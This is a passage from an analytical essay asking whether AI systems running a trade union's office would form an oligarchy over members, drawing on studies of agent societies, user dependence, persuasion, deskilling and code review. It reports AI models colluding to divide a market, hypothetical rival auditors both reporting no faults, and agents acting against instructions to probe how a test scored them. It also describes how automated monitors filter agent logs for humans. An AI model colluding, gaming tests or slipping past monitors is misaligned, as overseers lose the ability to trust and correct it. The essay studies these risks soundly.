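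*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that followers gathered around agents with high reputation scores, which come from other agents' votes, rather than around the most active agents. The study concludes that agents filter out noise. They may also be following a number that the site displays, as Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's models did. Either way, the finding is a reason not to assume that the busiest agents in Venkatesh and Cui's groups were the leaders.

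The most important question for oligarchy is whether the same agents stay on top. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) mapped who replied to whom each day and measured each agent's influence by the replies it received, giving more weight to replies from agents that received many themselves. A few agents stood out each day, but which ones did changed from day to day, and the leading agents' combined share of influence fell sharply after the first few days.

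Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking the agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts. The agents did not adjust their writing in response to the votes they received, and their posts did not become more similar in content to those they had commented on. By contrast, a member of Michels's party would have known who its leaders were and probably what they thought.

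These results are compatible with the extreme inequality of votes, because an early account can keep a large total of old votes while other agents attract the replies each day. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of lasting leaders to the lack of a shared memory. The reputation score already provides a little of that memory, and a union office's files would provide much more. If those files recorded which agent had handled each earlier dispute, the other agents might keep consulting the same one. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that AI agents in an office would have no lasting leaders.

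### How much of Moltbook was human

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) disputes Li and colleagues' assumption that no people take part in the conversations. Anyone with the key to an agent's account could post in its name. Several of the most widely shared screenshots, which newspapers had presented as signs of machine consciousness, came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. People also had a financial motive to take part, because agents could issue digital tokens on the site.

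This weakens Moltbook as a test of hierarchy without human ambition. A person who wanted attention for a product could have written an agent's posts or told it to seek followers. Some of the turnover among the leading agents might also have happened because their owners lost interest after a few days. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that the public record cannot show how much of the agents' behaviour came from their own decisions.

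Lee and colleagues argue that nobody has yet built a valid society of AI agents. In their view, such a society needs shared rules, autonomy, agents that pursue their own objectives, and enough members and lasting interaction for complex patterns to form. Moltbook is large enough, but there is little evidence that its agents pursue their own objectives. The agents in the letter game make autonomous choices, but the game is too simple and its agents are nearly interchangeable.

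That standard is stricter than the question about oligarchy requires. A union would want its AI office to consist of agents with different jobs and a common purpose, rather than independent objectives. Lee and colleagues expressly exclude such groups from their definition of a society. Venkatesh and Cui's groups worked together on assigned problems, so they are closer to an AI apparatus than Moltbook is, even though they are less like a society.

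### A united front without solidarity

AI agents with a common purpose might act together without the long tenure that Michels thought bound leaders together, or the esprit de corps that Merton saw among officials. Lee and colleagues treat a team with one agent to plan, another to carry out the plan and a third to review it as a single unit, because none of the agents has any purpose outside the team. If a supplier designed a union's office this way, its agents would act together from their first day. Whether they acted against the members would depend on the purpose the supplier had given them.

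Agents with opposing interests can also end up working together. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, each trying to maximise its own profit, divided a market between them although nobody had told them to collude. A union that uses two suppliers' systems to check each other could face the same problem. If each system's rating falls whenever the other reports a fault, both may do best by reporting nothing. In another experiment they cite, curbing such collusion required strict enforcement of rules. However, many of these markets had only two agents, and an unspoken agreement is harder to maintain among many.

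Favouritism could have a similar effect. In *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025), language models choosing between items such as products and academic papers from written descriptions picked those with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to favour summaries they had written, and that this preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing.

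Neither finding shows that AI models are loyal to one another. A model may rate familiar wording highly because it resembles the text that earned high scores in training. This preference could still harm members. For example, if a union asked an AI auditor to compare the office's AI-written draft with a member's objection, the auditor might side with the office because it preferred the draft's style. Rewriting both texts in the same style before the audit would remove part of this advantage.

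Protecting another system, for example by hiding its mistake from the people in charge or preventing them from switching it off, is different from preferring its prose. Agents can also act together against their instructions without being loyal to each other. According to an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, several hundred of OpenAI's agents acted together against their instructions during a test in July 2026. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, so a shared aim could explain their conduct without any loyalty.

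### Identical copies and human officials

Copies of one model can sometimes agree without communicating, whereas a hundred officials who want to agree usually have to talk to one another, and any of them may leak the plan. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A in their first meeting, before they had any experience of a partner. Each copy could therefore match the others by acting on its own preference.

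This advantage depends on the problem. Where the copies had no common preference at the start, they needed repeated meetings to agree. Copies can also become less alike as they gain different experiences. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, ten identical agents moved around a simulated space and exchanged messages for 100 steps, and by the end they differed in behaviour, memories and messages. Venkatesh and Cui's agents also shared a model but left much of their work unmerged. Copies may therefore agree easily on a simple choice but have as much trouble as people in settling a long dispute when each has read different documents. To test this, researchers would have to give the same office work to groups of copies and groups of people.

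Even where copies coordinate easily, the effect could help or harm members. Copies share their mistakes, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. If one misreads a clause in the employer's offer, the other may misread it the same way, and members could take the copies' agreement for confirmation. But members who discovered the mistake and had access to the copies' instructions might correct every copy with one change, whereas they would have to persuade a hundred human officials separately.

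### Hierarchy among agents and rule over people

Most of these studies concern hierarchy among agents, which is different from rule by agents over people. Members of a union with one dominant AI agent keep control if they can redirect or replace that agent. They might even find this easier than supervising a thousand equal agents, because they would know which one to question. Even with no dominant agent, members could lose control to a group of equal agents whose work nobody outside the group could follow.

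Venkatesh and Cui's experiment and the letter game had no members who could lose control. Moltbook's agents have human owners, but the studies measured how much attention agents gave one another, not whether they still followed their owners' wishes. If people wrote many of the posts, as *The Moltbook Illusion* suggests, those people had more control over their agents than the site's reputation implies.

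An experiment on rule over people would need human principals with the right to instruct and dismiss the agents. Researchers could vary how unequal the agents were and record how often the outcome matched what the principals would have chosen with full information. They could also have the principals try to replace the whole group, since principals who can replace one agent may still be unable to do without the group.

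Hierarchy among the agents could affect the principals by changing how much they have to read. If 512 agents produce fourteen new claims or subtasks for every merge, a committee with one evening a week to read the results will understand very little of them. A single agent could combine everything into a two-page recommendation that the committee would have time to read. The committee would then depend on that agent's choice of what to leave out, as the members Michels described depended on the official who wrote their summary report.

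## Studies of people who rely on AI

Michels observed that members felt gratitude and reverence towards their human leaders and left decisions to them. Research on chatbot users gives some evidence on whether people treat software the same way.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best-documented case of attachment is the protest after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English #keep4o posts from the first days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Some users had given the model a name, and several wrote as though a friend had died. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar comments in Japanese, alongside complaints that the new model reasoned badly.

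In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted them by content. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent. A post could count under two headings.

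These percentages describe protesters, who are unlikely to be typical users, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Still, the percentages are evidence against the suggestion in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) that the whole campaign was grief. Many protesters also had practical reasons for protesting or objected to losing a choice they had paid for.

### Six more months in service

The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It retired the model on 13 February 2026, 190 days after first removing it. According to Wu, people posted more around this second removal than in August, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision.

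By then OpenAI had used the feedback to give its newer models more personality, and it reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, but it suggests that the strong attachment expressed in thousands of posts was rare among users as a whole.

Even during the extra months, users could formally choose a model, but OpenAI kept real authority over which one answered. Wu recounts that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of the user's choice.

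Later models kept the qualities that people had liked in the old one. A human secretary gains nothing if his successor copies his manner, but the continuity matters to members, because a series of systems that all inspire attachment could be as hard to give up as one permanent secretary. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

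Union members, unlike GPT-4o's users, could vote on whether to retire their office's AI system. A devoted minority would lose if everyone voted, but Michels noted that few members came to meetings. In a union of 10,000 where 300 attend, 200 people who are fond of the system could keep it, although they are only 2 per cent of the membership.

### Gratitude without a sacrifice

The German members were grateful to leaders who had gone to prison for them, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing when it helps someone. Some of the users Lai quotes were thankful, including one who credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, but they valued its help rather than any sacrifice. None of the reasons in Wu's classification involves a debt to the model.

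This difference affects how easily members can replace the system. If they value it for its help, a successor that helps as much should satisfy most of them, and the move to OpenAI's newer models fits this prediction. A debt for past sacrifice is harder to transfer because the successor did not make the sacrifice. Members who felt they owed a leader his post because he had gone to prison would keep him even if a younger candidate might negotiate better.

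Some protesters did come close to feeling an obligation. They called the removal cruel or begged OpenAI not to kill the model, as if letting GPT-4o go would wrong it. People who believe that a system can suffer may feel bound to protect it even if it never made a sacrifice for them. In Lai's account, some also thought their companion could exist only on that model. This kind of loyalty resembles Michels's gratitude more closely than ordinary satisfaction does, though it seems much less common.

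Researchers could separate the two feelings by giving groups of people the same good settlement, negotiated either by an AI system or by a person who had visibly lost something to get it. They could then offer each group a better negotiator. If gratitude for sacrifice matters, the people with the human negotiator should be slower to switch.

### Asking an AI system what to do

Michels also thought that the masses needed guidance and revered those who gave it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for related behaviour in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

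The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user. Because a single conversation seldom reveals what a user values or what they do afterwards, the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. They counted harm as actual only when the user showed signs of it, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written.

| Category | What could happen to the user | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs of actual harm, share of conversations |
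|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Comes to believe something false | 0.076 per cent | 0.048 per cent |
| Value judgement distortion | Adopts the AI's moral verdicts in place of their own | Between 0.01 and 0.076 per cent | None detected |
| Action distortion | Lets the AI make decisions that depend on personal values | Between 0.01 and 0.076 per cent | 0.018 per cent |

The last column includes conversations with moderate as well as severe potential. Its figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never go back to tell the chatbot.

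Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about society and culture, and under 1 per cent of those about software. Questions about a union's policy are probably closer to society and culture than to software, so the overall averages may understate the risk for members.

Some users also showed something like veneration for the AI, which Sharma and colleagues call authority projection. In severe cases, they addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, but more often they treated it as an expert or mentor. Authority projection was rarer than severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, which appeared in about one conversation in 300. Some of the apparent worship was role play, and the classifier also picked up users who made the AI call *them* master. Its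 ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test.

In the conversations flagged for moral judgements or personal decisions, users usually asked for direction themselves and rarely argued with the answer. This follows partly from the definitions, since the researchers were looking for people who had handed over their judgement, though it also resembles the need for guidance that Michels described. The researchers stress that deferring to someone isn't necessarily harmful. A member who asks an AI system whether a clause is lawful may be getting good advice.

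In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were rated positively more often than average. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average where they had come to believe something false, perhaps because they had not noticed the error. A developer who trained a system on such ratings could therefore encourage dependence without intending to. But when the researchers tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers in training, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

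The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users had become more dependent or different people had begun leaving ratings.

### Accepting wrong answers

Records of ordinary use seldom show whether the AI was right, but experimenters can deliberately give people wrong advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could answer questions or admit that they did not know. Participants with access to AI advice almost never admitted this, although the advice was usually wrong.

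When nothing depended on accuracy, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Suppose someone working alone answers six of ten questions, gets four of them right, and says "I don't know" to the other four. With AI, she answers all ten and gets three right. Most of the extra wrong answers could be to questions she would have left blank, but the fall from four right to three means that the AI also led her to give a wrong answer to at least one question she would have got right alone.

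This is surprising because people usually give too little weight to advice. In earlier research that the study cites, people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. The study suggests that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave measured a similar effect in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 people. In the first, access to an AI assistant raised accuracy on reasoning problems by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. If these figures held in general, using the assistant would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than three times in eight, so relying on it could be sensible even for people who never checked its answers.

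For a union, it may matter more that members stop saying "I don't know" than that some answers are wrong. Members who realise they don't understand a wage claim can postpone the vote or hire an auditor. If a chatbot's explanation makes them think they understand it, they have no reason to do either.

When participants in the five experiments were paid for accuracy, they consulted the AI less, admitted ignorance somewhat more often and gave more correct answers. They were therefore able to judge for themselves but had been less willing to without payment. This fits the earlier argument that members neglect small matters because checking them isn't worth the time. But even paid participants admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI, so low stakes cannot be the whole explanation.

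### Trust in chatbots and in representatives

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, has surveyed people in about 70 countries on whether they trust AI. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the finding differently: 58 per cent trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28 per cent say the same of elected officials. The two statements are not equivalent, because if everyone who trusts officials also trusts a chatbot, only 30 per cent trust the chatbot but not officials.

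Fewer people would prefer an AI system to make decisions for them. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 38 per cent of about 1,000 people in one survey round thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly over three rounds in 2025, and that people trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. A round of that size has about 15 people per country, too few to show much about any one country. The comparison with government representatives may also reflect a low opinion of politicians more than a high opinion of AI.

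Surveys about governments' use of AI are less favourable. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), which covers 33 countries, found that just over four in ten people believed AI could help governments improve services or reduce costs. Fewer expected governments to provide proper safeguards, such as human oversight. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) describes most people as sceptical, though many gave neutral answers or said they did not know.

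Both sets of results could be accurate. People choose their own chatbot and can close it, whereas a government's system makes decisions about them whether they like it or not. A union's office system would be closer to the government's. The Collective Intelligence Project also found that about 34 per cent trusted AI companies, compared with 55 per cent who trusted chatbots, so union members might become more wary if they thought about who supplied the system.

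In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* warns that doctors may react this way too, or may defer to AI when their own judgement is better.

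Aversion protects members only from mistakes they can see. A doctor may notice when software marks healthy tissue as suspicious. Union members who accept a 3 per cent pay rise on an AI system's advice will probably never learn that the employer would have paid 4 per cent, so they may keep trusting a poor negotiator.

### Persuasion by volume

Michels thought that crowds responded to an orator's voice, quickness and jokes. A text chatbot has no voice, but it can still be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell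 participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

The table shows how far each group of people moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
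| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

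The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds.

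The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were barely more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. Members who judge a case by how many facts support it are using a shortcut, much like those who judged a negotiator by his fluency. An AI system can persuade members this way without a crowd, since it can talk to each of them separately.

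These systems had instructions to persuade, whereas a union would presumably instruct its system to inform members, which might make it less one-sided. But the researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, because earlier work had found this the most effective method. A union's assistant could therefore win members over without being told to, if it answered every question about a draft wage claim with dozens of facts in the claim's favour. Limiting the length of its answers might help, though an AI under such a limit was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

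Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters little if members vote on the evening of the conversation. It is a stronger reason to doubt that one conversation could win lasting loyalty, but the experiments did not test the repeated persuasion that members would encounter if they used the system every week. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A shop steward whom members had known for years might do better against an AI than a champion debater did.

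### Losing the skill to do without it

Relying on AI could also make members less able to manage without it, whatever they felt about it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after.

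Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have caused the fall. The patients examined without the software may have differed between the two periods, or detection may vary with the season. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way. The introduction to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, also calls the evidence scarce, and notes that studies of everyday practice have raised doubts about whether the software improves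 detection as much as early trials suggested.

Randomised experiments provide better evidence about learning a skill than about losing one. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish school students, some of whom were given a chatbot for mathematics practice. These students did 48 per cent better in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent in a test afterwards, while the others averaged 67 per cent.

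In a union, the remaining human staff are most like the Polish doctors, because they used to draft wage claims themselves. Most members never had this skill to lose, but they would need someone who had it if they voted to switch the AI systems off. If the staff were out of practice and new recruits had learned the job with AI, switching the systems off would become harder each year, even for members who felt no gratitude or reverence towards them. The union could keep its staff in practice by having them draft some claims without AI, but it would have to accept slower work and perhaps worse claims.

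## AI systems doing delegated work

Software companies already hand much of their routine work to AI systems, and they keep records of who wrote and who checked each change to a program. These records can show whether people lose control of the work even when nobody is trying to take it. The engineers and managers at these companies are paid to check the work and know more about it than most union members would. If they cannot keep up, volunteers in a union probably could not either.

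### More changes than reviewers can read

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

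The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that people commented on also fell, from 39 to about 21 per cent. The table converts these percentages into approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
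|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but nine times as many changes went through without any human review.

The growth in volume is more than enough to explain why a smaller share of changes received comments, without assuming that reviewers became lazy or began to revere the software. If each reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of changes, the share with comments would have fallen from 39 per cent to 39 × 1.5/3.1, or about 19 per cent. The actual share was 21 per cent, and the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout.

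Another comparison counts against deference. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those written by AI were no less likely to get a human review. The AI-written changes received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to approval. When reviewers looked at AI's work, they seem to have examined it at least as closely as their colleagues' work.

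The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some reviewers may have read the change and had no comments. Others were probably rubber-stamping, as the principal does in Aghion and Tirole's model when only the agent knows what the projects would yield. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI review and approve some changes without waiting for a person.

He and colleagues detected no harm from the thinner review. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and in the weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that works but will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on it, so other companies may see a smaller increase in output. Still, a company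 can apparently lose sight of a third of its own changes without being worse off for now, so someone who looked only at results would not notice the loss of control.

### Fifty cases a week

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it measured.

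About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another automated system examines records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports that the second system flags one or two records in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people see about one in every one or two million this way. Staff also set the agents' tasks and supervise the results, but for anything they miss, the company depends on software to choose which 50 cases people should look at.

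The party members Michels studied were in a similar position when they had to rely on an official's summary. They could vote on what it mentioned. This arrangement could arise without anyone at Anthropic wanting it for its own sake, because no staff of ordinary size could read 50 million records a week.

People could partly check the software's choices by reading a random sample of records, which would catch common faults that the software did not flag. If they read 300 records and found no misconduct, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one record in 100 contained any they could recognise. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, they would have to read about three million records, so finding rare failures practically requires an automated search.

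AI also creates work that nobody would otherwise have done. In a company survey, Anthropic employees said that 27 per cent of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they would not have done without it. Most said they could "fully delegate" only up to a fifth of their work, so much of the rest needed checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

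People have kept more control over what to do than over how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 programming sessions, found that in a typical session people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. This division between principals and apparatus looks sensible but can be hard to maintain. Union members may decide to ask for a 5 per cent rise and leave the details to their AI office. If the office offers to give up a day's holiday in exchange, it has made an execution decision that many members would have wanted to make themselves.

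The same study found that people with more expertise got more work out of Claude per instruction. Members who know little about wage bargaining would therefore probably get less from the same system than the employer's specialists would.

### Who writes the report

Principals who cannot read the work have to rely on reports about it, and an AI apparatus can write those too. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that an agent based on Claude classified the 15,000 tasks behind the figures in Anthropic's index, so Claude helped to judge how much Claude had done. The classification may well be accurate, but it could overstate Claude's contribution by crediting it with a colleague's idea, or understate it by missing Claude's part in one. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

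An honest report can leave out what its readers most need to know. The company that He and colleagues studied judged its progress by the number of pull requests it merged. That number correctly showed that output had doubled, but it could not show that people had stopped reviewing a third of the changes. This information could go unreported without anyone concealing it, because nobody had asked how many changes were reviewed.

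Outsiders can catch some of these faults. METR (2026) reviewed the part of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report on AI research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and question wording. It also objected to how Anthropic had presented the evidence. METR did not have to repeat Anthropic's research to find these problems, but it did need to know how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. Union members could ask their AI office to explain its conclusions in the same way, but they would need somebody able to understand the explanation.

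Anthropic says it will also let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. That would be better than a published summary. But the evaluators will have the same 50 million records a week to search, and will presumably use AI to do it.

A report's length and clarity are also no longer good evidence of the work behind it. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, notes that reviewers of scientific papers used to take a long, clear manuscript as a sign of months of effort, but an author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. Union members could likewise pay less attention to how thorough a report seems and more to any hard evidence that comes with it.

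Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can read it much as they might read a clerk's working notes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that this reasoning can reveal an intention to misbehave, but that some misconduct will still escape notice and that future training methods could make the reasoning less informative. For union members, the reasoning would be another report from the apparatus, usually longer than the draft it explained.

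### Replacing a system and doing without one

Michels conceded that a party can at least change its leaders, and a union should find AI systems easier to change than people. The union can start a new copy of a system in minutes with the same skills, whereas a new secretary may need years to learn the job. If a system's own notes have caused it to behave badly, the union can delete them. It can test a competing system on last year's grievances before signing a contract, and keep a full record of what each system did. Replacing a system also doesn't mean removing someone who expects to keep the post in return for twenty years of service.

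The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* switched AI suppliers. Its developers first used the programming tool Cursor and then, from July 2025, increasingly used Anthropic's Claude Code. The company dropped Cursor in February 2026, and output per developer reached a new high in April. This is good evidence that an organisation can drop one AI supplier without much disruption when it already has another. It is weaker evidence about changing models, because Cursor lets users choose among models from several developers, including Anthropic, and some of the company's developers may have used the same model in both tools.

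Giving up all the AI tools would have been much more expensive. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. To maintain that output without AI, the company would have needed about twice as many developers, or about one and a half times as many by He and colleagues' more cautious estimate of AI's contribution. It would also have had to reorganise its reviews and find people who could maintain code that nobody had read. A union's members might likewise be free to replace any particular system but unable to do without AI, much as Michels's party could replace any one official from the Berlin school but still needed officials.

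Human skills may disappear before AI takes over the work that needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that firms and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. Young lawyers who think AI will soon draft most wage claims may specialise in something else. The union would then find nobody to hire, even if its own staff had kept their skills.

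A new system may also share the faults of the old one, because different developers train their models on much of the same text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* group of journals, with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers. Agreement can mean that both reviewers are right, so this does not prove that the AI reviewers missed the same things. But it does mean that a second AI system differs less from the first than a second person would.

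The way companies now build AI could strengthen this resemblance. If Claude does a quarter of the research that goes into the next Claude, a fault it cannot recognise in itself may be harder to remove from its successor. The people who still supervise that research may notice the fault. A union's members would have less chance to, since they would see only that the new system's summaries agreed with the old one's.

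A union could measure its dependence on AI systems by switching them off for a week every year, at a quiet time, and seeing what went wrong. If the staff managed without them, the members would know that their threat to dismiss the systems was credible. The test would also reveal problems, such as staff being unable to find the strike fund's accounts, when no strike depended on solving them.

### When institutions no longer need people

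An oligarchy of human officials depends on the people it rules. Michels's leaders needed members to pay dues, vote for the party and go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has done more to keep institutions useful to people than we usually notice. People control institutions explicitly through voting and consumer choice, but states have also educated their citizens and extended their rights because they wanted skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. If AI systems supply the labour and the revenue, states have less reason to do this, and voting alone may prove a weaker control than people had thought.

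Rulers' need for human officials also checks their power, because police officers and clerks can refuse orders. Frederick the Great's officials obstructed the abolition of serfdom in this way, but others have obstructed tyrants. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI officials, if their masters succeed in controlling them, would not build their own power bases, take part in corruption or challenge authority out of personal conviction. They list this among the reasons governments will want such officials. An apparatus that never resists is easier to direct, whether by the government or by anyone else who gains command of it.

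In this account, organisations that keep people closely involved work more slowly, so they lose ground to organisations that do not. This can happen even if no leader is ambitious and no AI system seeks power. A union that insisted on reading every draft might take a week to answer an employer's offer, while the employer's AI system could answer in an hour. The company with the doubled output partly fits this account, since it kept up its pace by bypassing its human reviewers. But the pressure came from a manager's target, and the study did not show that the company would have lost to a competitor if it had kept the reviewers.

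The best historical evidence that Kulveit and colleagues offer comes from rentier states, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxes. Norway is a counterexample, since it has a large oil income and has remained a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that established institutions can survive when the state comes to depend less on taxing its citizens. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers and officials, and the argument about AI concerns a state that needs them for neither role.

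*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several accounts of gradual disempowerment, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument for gradual disempowerment does require AI to become good enough to replace people in nearly all important work. If progress stopped while institutions still needed many people, those people would keep some of their influence.

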